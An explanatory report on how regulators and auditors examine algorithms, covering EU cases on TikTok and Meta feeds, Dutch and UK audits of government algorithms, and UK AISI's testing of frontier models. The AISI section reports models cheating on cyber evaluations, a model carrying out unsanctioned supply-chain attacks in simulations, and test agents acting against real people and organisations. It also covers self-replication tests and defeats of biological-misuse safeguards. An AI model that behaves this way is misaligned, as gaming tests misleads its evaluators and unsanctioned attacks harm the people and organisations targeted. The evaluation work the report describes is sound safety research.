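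Lawyers also disagree about how far the DSA reaches. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and attributed the decision to its strategic and symbolic value. Article 35 supports the Commission's side, since it lists changes to a service's design and recommender system among the measures a platform may have to take. The harder question is probably whether the Commission can insist on a particular change, such as switching off infinite scroll, when a company says a milder one would do.

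A narrower finding about minors' TikTok accounts followed on 24 July. One setting allowed the "For You" feed to recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user. The European Commission said TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos this way. Examiners can establish that such a setting exists much more easily than they can establish compulsive use, because they can open an account and look.

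### TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed, in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender system.

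Martin describes the evidence in more detail than the notices on addictive design do. Officials obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video may look harmless, but the officials were concerned about the effect of hundreds or thousands in a row. Choosing these videos also kept arguments about censorship out of the case, because the Commission was not asking TikTok to remove anything.

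TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments and built tools to address them, but the Commission judged the tools ineffective. TikTok's technique for varying the feed did too little, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which draws on the full press release, reports the Commission's explanation that the button stops working because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

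A simplified version of the ranking formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a feed multiplies the chance that a user will finish a video by a weight of 1, then subtracts 0.1 if the user has marked similar videos "not interested". A user who has pressed "not interested" on dieting videos still has a 60% chance of finishing the next one, so it scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. A cooking video with a 40% chance scores 0.40, so the dieting video stays on top. If the company cut the weight on finishing from 1 to 0.4, the dieting video would score 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14 and the cooking video 0.16, so pressing the button would move the cooking video to the top.

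An examiner with a test account could press the button and count how many dieting videos still appeared. To show that they appeared because of the weight the algorithm gives to viewing time, the examiner would need the company's documents or a test of the kind Ofcom can order. The Commission's proposed remedies depend on showing this cause, since it wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on what users say they want.

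One official told journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is reasonable for the finding that the tools fail, because the failure is visible in what users receive. It is less convincing for the claim about viewing time, unless the internal documents describe how TikTok weighs its signals. They may well, but the Commission has not published them.

The figure of 20,000 videos is not very informative by itself. If they came from accounts, the number of accounts would matter more, because videos on one account tend to resemble one another. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier for test accounts, 40 accounts with 500 videos each would provide about as much information as 770 independent videos. If the 20,000 videos came from 4,000 accounts instead, they would be equivalent to about 16,700 independent videos.

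Officials said that they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools and kept the specific test methods secret so that platforms could not game the tests. That risk is real, but secrecy also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. For now, TikTok is the only outsider with a right to examine the evidence, and it has a strong interest in disputing it. The company has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

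TikTok may hold better evidence than any regulator could collect from outside. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review. The company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One user in that group was a 16-year-old American who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

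If TikTok chose such a group at random, comparing it with other users would show what the changes achieved. Suppose body-image videos made up 30% of recommendations for heavy viewers in the control group and 24% for heavy viewers with the changes. With millions of users on each side, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The changes would have cut exposure by a fifth, and lawyers could then debate whether that reduction is "effective". Martin does not report that the Commission used data from this group.

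The TikTok investigation has affected policy even though the Commission has not yet reached a decision. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the investigation had directly inspired this provision.

### Where the cases stand

No case about the ranking or addictive design of a social media feed had ended in a final infringement decision by early December 2026.

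| Case | Latest step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Closed without a finding of infringement |
| TikTok and election risks | Proceedings opened, December 2024 | Open, no published finding |
| X's recommender system | Investigation extended, January 2026 | Open, no published finding |
| TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | Awaiting a final decision |
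| Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | Awaiting a final decision |
| "Rabbit holes" on Facebook and Instagram | Investigation continuing, July 2026 | Open, no published finding |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Awaiting a final decision |

In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, covering the transparency of its recommendations among other things. This is the closest the Commission has come to a final decision on a recommender system, but as with TikTok Lite, it did not formally establish an infringement.

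By early November 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA: €120 million on X, €200 million on Temu and, in July, €550 million on AliExpress. The time from preliminary findings to fine was almost 17 months for X, 10 for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come between December 2026 and July 2027, and one on the "For You" feed between September 2027 and April 2028. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and cases about the design of a feed may well take longer, because a company has more to lose from changing its main product than from adding an advertising archive.

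Before the Commission makes any decision, the company can examine the file and reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The company can then challenge the decision in court. The first independent test of the Commission's evidence may therefore come years after the examiners gathered it, when the version of the feed they studied no longer exists.

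### Audits that platforms pay for

Under Article 37, very large platforms also have to hire an independent auditor every year, at their own expense, to check whether they comply with the DSA. The auditor's report goes to the Commission. In principle, this greatly helps its small staff, since the big accounting firms can send more people into a company than the Commission can.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares four of them, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, in three areas: control over recommendations, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect records, interview managers, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. These techniques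 suit accounting controls that work the same way each month, but they are less suited to a feed that keeps changing as it learns from new data.

The auditors applied different tests to the same rules. The DSA forbids advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In Meta's audits, this meant the age users had stated, so a 12-year-old who signed up as an adult counted as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no error rate or description of the method.

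KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it could not determine whether the options for changing recommendations had worked properly throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while platforms whose auditors admitted no such difficulty received positive ones. If this pattern continued, auditors who looked harder would produce worse results for their clients, which would discourage thorough audits because clients choose and pay their auditors. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more detailed tests.

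Part of the problem is that the DSA leaves some terms undefined, and a platform that supplies its own definitions has some influence over whether it passes an audit. In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) compared how platforms and auditors interpreted the rules on recommender systems. The DSA says that users must be able to reach the controls "directly and easily". Pinterest took this to mean a pop-up that users could reach with one click, followed by a setting two clicks away. Snap defined "easily accessible" as "available to all users".

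Chapman found the most thorough check at YouTube, where the auditor inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings. Facebook's auditor worked mainly from documents. X's auditor cut back its planned testing because it lacked experts to guide the work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* includes tables that describe another problem at TikTok, where the auditor asked the company to evaluate its own settings against internal benchmarks.

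### Checking the auditors

The Commission needs people who can tell whether an auditor's method was capable of detecting a problem. The Facebook audit, for instance, examined "a sample change" to a recommender system. If a company mishandled one change in ten, an auditor who checked a single change at random would miss the fault 90% of the time. An auditor who checked ten would still miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and would have to check 29 to bring that below 5%. A lawyer who read the positive conclusion might not think to ask about the sample size.

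Technical staff can also notice when an auditor has relied on a platform's information about itself. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who accepted such explanations would have certified a false description of the algorithm.

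State examiners can use test accounts to independently check the audit conclusions that matter most, without repeating the whole audit. If their results differ from the audit's, Article 67 lets the Commission put questions to both the audit firm and the platform.

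## Inspections of algorithms that governments use themselves

When an agency uses an algorithm to choose which benefit claims or cars to check, the state owns the system or pays for it. Government examiners can therefore ask other officials for the code and case files, without the kind of legal orders that the European Commission sends to TikTok. The main remaining obstacles are that some agencies never recorded what examiners need to know, outside suppliers run some of the software, and too few people can examine it.

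### What the digital services did

National digital services are teams of engineers and designers that governments set up to improve their own websites and software. They built and repaired public services and did very little auditing of algorithms, although they seemed well suited to it.

The Obama administration founded the US Digital Service in August 2014, after the troubled launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov. A second team, 18F, had started that March as an in-house consultancy for federal agencies, according to Gizmodo's *How 18F transformed government technology and why its elimination matters*. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) describes it as perhaps best known for helping the tax authority create a free website for filing returns. The engineers must have read a lot of other agencies' code, but their task was to make services work, not to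 check whether an algorithm treated people fairly. Technical units probably owe more to the hiring routes these teams pioneered than to any audit.

Neither team survived early 2025 in its old form. On 20 January, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service, after Elon Musk's cost-cutting project (Goldman, 2025, *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*). The administration closed 18F on 1 March. The General Services Administration, 18F's parent agency, told staff that it had identified 18F as "non-critical", according to Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025).

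The UK's Government Digital Service also mainly builds services, but it runs the country's public register of government algorithms. Departments write the entries about their own tools, so auditors can use the register as a source, but it is not itself an audit. Audit offices, a much older kind of institution, have done the best-documented inspections.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checks how the national government spends money and operates. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up with government organisations and published it with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The list covers governance and accountability, data and model, privacy, IT management and ethics. For each risk, auditors look for a measure that limits it. They might ask whether anyone has checked the results for bias, or who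 can change the data.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives the results of the first inspection.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
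| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Decides on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Several faults, including no check for bias |
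| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national has already registered | Several faults, including unclear responsibilities with a supplier |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Several faults, including unclear responsibilities with a supplier |

Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An IT auditor could have found this without knowing machine learning. The problems went beyond bias and model quality, which get most of the public attention.

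*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the Court used a risk analysis to choose the nine, so the pass rate of one in three is weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general. The audit does show that an agency can meet the requirements even for a system that partly automates decisions, like the one for drivers' medical fitness.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the faults. The police and the migration service responded less willingly, which the Court called particularly worrying. The Court can recommend changes but cannot order them. It also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

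### An algorithm on the motorway

The Court has continued these inspections in its yearly audit of the ministries. In May 2026 it asked for improvements to the algorithm that customs officers use for export controls, and rated the export control policy mediocre, partly for that reason (Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026)).

The Algemene Rekenkamer examined a police system called iTrechter more closely in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). Cameras read the number plates of passing cars, and the software compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car fits a profile, the system reports a "hit" and officers decide whether to follow it up. A hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers.

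The auditors checked 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires for iTrechter. They had also been planning for five years to replace its outdated software.

The police did not record what the motorway team's hits led to, which is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to judge the algorithm. If records showed, for example, that officers stopped 1,000 cars after hits and found evidence of a crime in 50, an auditor could compare that 5% with the rate for cars that officers stopped on their own judgement and see whether the software helped. Without such records, even an auditor with full access cannot calculate what share of hits officers followed up or what share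 proved useful.

Parliament's digital affairs committee then put questions to the Court, whose answers, in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), were more direct about discrimination. According to the Court, the police had objective grounds for the characteristics in the profiles, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a profile doesn't mention a group but flags its members more often because they share an innocent habit. For about half of the profiles the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data in them.

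According to the Court's main report, the police try to refine a profile when they notice it flagging such a group. Without records of the results, they may well not notice. The Court had already criticised the police in 2022 for not checking a different algorithm for bias, so such checks had still not become routine after four years of audits.

### Registers

Auditors need a list of systems to choose sensibly which ones to examine. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an inventory, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, based on answers from 70 government organisations. They were using or had tested 433 AI systems, 120 of them in regular use. The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and only 5% appeared in the national algorithm register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

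The register had grown to 1,450 descriptions from across the public sector by 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). More than half of them, 757, are in the residual category "other algorithms". The register also lists 653 "impactful" algorithms and 41 high-risk AI systems.

The register's coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, but about four in ten of the 342 municipalities had published none, and only 2 of the 25 regional health services had published any. An organisation with no entries may use no algorithms or may not have registered them, and the register does not show which. The government explained in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that agencies may keep some systems off the register, for example to protect criminal investigations, but must then log them internally.

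The UK equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template the government first published in November 2021. It has two tiers, a short description for the public and a detailed one for specialists. The detailed tier names the responsible team and any supplier, and describes the model, its data, the risks, how staff use the tool, and how people can appeal.

Few bodies completed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) while it was voluntary. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to, and in December it set out which tools the rule covered in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). That is probably why sources date the requirement to either 2024 or 2025. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's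 *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 in April 2026 and reported that departments had met a target of publishing records for every tool they had identified by March 2025.

That target left out the public bodies attached to departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector, such as local councils, to publish records. It also allows exemptions where publishing a record could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process.

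A published record can also tell the reader little. In December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record for a model that looks for fraud in requests for benefit advances. DWP withheld 17 fields under the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, including the model's name, which appears in the record's title. Withholding the model's architecture is understandable, since fraudsters could use the details, but it is harder to see how they would benefit from knowing how complete the training data was.

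### A fairness analysis of a welfare model

The same model is the subject of an unusually detailed fairness analysis. People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent and refers the riskiest requests to officials, who approve or decline them without being told that the model referred them.

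The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed its analysis of bias only under outside pressure. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal assessment from February 2024, which Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes. The assessment found significant disparities for every characteristic the department analysed, including age, disability and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

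DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. For each group, analysts calculated how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely an official was to decline a referred request. They counted a referral as correct if the official declined the request. They then divided each figure by the same figure for a comparison group, so a ratio of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely for the group being studied. The department calls any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 "notable".

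| Group | Comparison group | Referral by the model | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
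| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data, so its high figure of 49 is weaker evidence of a fault than the result for people aged 55 to 65. If the model referred 20 of every 1,000 applicants aged 35 to 44 and half of those referrals were correct, 10 people would face a needless check. At the published ratios, it would refer 56 of every 1,000 applicants aged 55 to 65, and only 29% of those referrals would be correct, so about 40 people would face a needless check.

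The department regards a result as good when both ratios are on the same side of 1, as they are for couples, whose ratios are both below 1. That test is too lenient, because a group can pass it and still face more needless checks. With the same starting figures for single claimants, the model would refer about 17 of every 1,000 couples' requests and be right about 2 of them. Couples would then face 15 needless checks per 1,000 requests, against 10 for single people, even though the model refers couples less often. The difference would disappear if only about a fifth of single claimants' referrals were correct. The department published the ratios but not the underlying rates, so outsiders can't tell whether couples actually face more needless checks.

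Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions, so there are no results for race, sex or disability. A "correct" referral means only that an official declined the payment, which does not prove fraud.

The department concluded that there were minimal concerns of discrimination and kept the model running, but said it would retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It noted that an official always makes the decision and that a referral typically delays an approved payment by one day. It also found that the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at detecting fraud. The department can make that comparison because it sends officials a random selection of requests that the model rates as low-risk, which gives it the kind of record that the Dutch police lacked.

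The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an outside body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, has since looked at the model, visiting the department and seeing classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was satisfied that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model, and it took no further action. This doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. A model can produce such a gap without using nationality if it uses something else that differs between the groups, such as how recently a person's records begin. The IMA could not publish the details, so readers have to trust its judgement.

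### Suppliers and staff

Outsourcing can leave a company in control of an algorithm that the government uses. The Dutch identity office had outsourced the development and management of its passport photo algorithm, and could not independently verify that it judged photographs correctly. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination, presumably because such software may reject some people's photographs more often than others'. The office depended on its supplier nearly as much as a regulator examining a social media feed depends on the platform. Unlike the regulator, though, a customer can include the right to test the software in its contract.

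Staff shortages are harder to fix through contracts. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that smaller organisations more often lag on transparency because they have little capacity left to manage the technology they adopt. In July 2025, only 12% of the IT systems that the justice ministry considered high-risk had security accreditation, which the minister blamed mainly on a lack of staff.

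The Court of Audit also has limited capacity. It examines three algorithms in each yearly audit, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to inspect the 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024, so the agencies will have to do most of the checking themselves.

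## Tests of what AI models can do

AISI's staff test frontier models by setting them tasks and marking the results. An auditor can judge a welfare model by reading its code and following up the cases it flagged, but those methods would not reveal whether a frontier model can break into a company's network or plan a biology experiment. The staff have run these tests since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to AISI.

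### From a risk to a score

A test begins with a risk, such as a model helping a criminal to hack into computers. The examiners work out which skills the criminal would need and write tasks that require them, preferably tasks that a computer can mark. In a "capture the flag" puzzle, for instance, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Software can mark thousands of attempts by checking whether the model returned the right string. Speed matters because developers often give AISI only a short time with a model before release, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). But a model can cheat if only its final answer is checked, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

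Answers about biology and chemistry are harder to mark. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. In longer tasks, the model writes every step of a laboratory procedure, and other AI models score it from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the procedure lacks something essential and would not work. AISI checked these scores by trying some of the procedures in a laboratory.

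A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a specialist would do. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model that answers half the questions correctly outperforms the experts in both subjects. AISI grades the difficulty of cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten.

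A model by itself only produces text, so the examiners also have to surround it with software, known as a scaffold, that lets it run commands, search the web and use the results in its next step. They also limit how much the model can do, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Working on the prompts, tools and limits to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it can change the result considerably. When AISI's staff worked for two weeks on improving the scaffold for one leading model, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. A model may therefore score low because the examiners put too little time into elicitation, and not only because it lacks the ability.

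Because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, AISI normally runs each task ten times. It calculates a success rate for each task, averages these rates and reports the uncertainty as a standard error:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates, a measure of how much they differ, and n is the number of tasks. Suppose a model averages 50% on 50 tasks and s is 0.4, because it nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. The standard error is 0.4 / √50, or about 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 39% to 61%. Unlimited attempts at the same 50 tasks would reduce the standard error only to about 5.5 points, while using 200 tasks would reduce it to 2.8. The same is true of test accounts on a video platform.

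### Inspect, the testing software

AISI built testing software called Inspect and released it as open source in April 2024. To write a test, an examiner supplies the tasks, the steps and tools available to the model, and the scoring rule. Inspect then runs the test, keeps a transcript and calculates the scores. The same test can run on models from different developers, so the examiner doesn't have to rebuild it for each new release.

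AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations to the software in November 2024, and a toolkit for running AI agents in sealed-off environments in August 2025. Agents are models that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. Another tool, Inspect Scout, helps staff analyse transcripts that are too long and numerous to read in full. According to AISI, a more recent tool, optstop, repeats each test only until the estimate is precise enough. This saves money when one run of a difficult cyber test can cost hundreds of dollars.

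Other examiners also use Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, moved its evaluations to Inspect from software it had written itself. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, adapted a public test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents so that it would run on Inspect. Anyone can download the software without telling AISI, so no complete list of users exists.

Outsiders cannot repeat all of AISI's results, even though its Inspect software is open. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because a good test of whether a model can help with a dangerous procedure is also a partial guide to that procedure. Outsiders can check how Inspect calculates a score, but they have to trust that AISI chose the right tasks for its most serious findings.

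### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Success rates are hard to compare over time because tasks that were difficult in 2023 may be too easy by 2026. AISI therefore also uses a measure from METR, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a human expert would need.

To calculate it, examiners first estimate how long an expert would spend on each task, then run the model on all of them. They fit a curve to the results, which usually shows success falling as tasks get longer:

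success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model would complete about 86% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Someone who needed this "one-hour" model to succeed 80% of the time could rely on it only for tasks of up to 15 minutes.

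The same measure gives a rate of progress:

doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(later length / earlier length)

If the length grows from 1 hour to 8 hours in 12 months, it has doubled three times (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8), or once every four months.

In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It described this as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. In its 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that the length had been doubling "every few months", that the rate had increased over time and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. Starting from one-hour tasks in mid-2025, models would be able to complete tasks of nearly 5 hours by the end of 2026 if the length doubled every eight months, and of about 23 hours if it doubled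 every four.

AISI based its figures for cyber tasks on experts' estimates of how long a person would need, not on timed attempts. If the experts guessed twice the true time for every task, the task lengths would be too high but the doubling time would stay the same. If they overestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, progress would look faster than it was.

### The Trends Report as a record of 2025

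When AISI published the Trends Report, it acknowledged that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 but does not name them, so it shows how the best available model improved but not which company built it.

| Area | Earlier result | Latest result in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% success |
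| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts' score, 2022 | 60% above experts' score, 2025 |
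| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

The biology figures are relative to the experts' score. The experts got 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. On questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%, which is almost 90% higher. By mid-2025, models also beat experts on questions that included photographs, such as one of bacteria growing in a dish.

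Models did worse when they had to complete a whole task. In one test, AISI asked them to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases, even without being told which ones they needed, but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from published papers. Some developers restrict such tools to approved users, and that restriction would be much less effective if an agent could rebuild the tools from a description.

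The self-replication tests measure skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining money, renting computing power and passing an identity check. AISI's figures come from 11 simplified tasks. The best models did well at the early stages but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being asked.

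In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned "supply-chain attacks" in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In such an attack, a hacker tampers with software that the real target is likely to install. By then AISI also had its own incident to investigate, in which agents in a cyber test that summer had acted against real people and organisations. The Trends Report's reassuring remarks about spontaneous behaviour were therefore out of date within a year, at least for hacking.

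### From puzzles to whole networks

Cyber results changed even more. Capture-the-flag puzzles had served AISI well while models were weak, but a puzzle usually tests one or two skills. A real intruder has to explore a network, recover from mistakes and combine many small gains. Ghanem listed the puzzles' main weaknesses as a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and realistic connections between machines.

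When the Trends Report came out, models were still weak on these. AISI had divided one attack into nine stages and published results for the first three. Models increasingly completed the easiest one but seldom completed the other two.

Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, reported that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, and that no model had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI said in May that a Claude Mythos model had since completed Cooling Tower and had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity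 Benchmarks*.

At the eight-month doubling time, a model that could do one-hour tasks in mid-2025 would have been followed by one that could do tasks of about two and a half hours by the next spring. A 60% success rate on a 20-hour task is far above that. The comparison is loose, because the range is a single task and AISI had deliberately left a way in, but it is consistent with AISI's finding that progress had sped up. AISI described the gains of April 2026 as among the largest it had seen since it began testing.

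### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, says the aim is to test whether a model can find and exploit a route through a network where nobody has deliberately planted one.

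AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
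| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which most headlines reported. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some articles compared it with the five months AISI spent building the range, which doesn't show how long a person would take to break into it. AISI has not published a time for human attackers.

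A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so twelve successes do not prove that the model always succeeds. The greater uncertainty is about other networks. All the runs took place on the same range, so even a thousand more would reveal little about how the model would do against a company with different software and mistakes.

The way the models worked surprised AISI. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

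Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start of the test than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a network once inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

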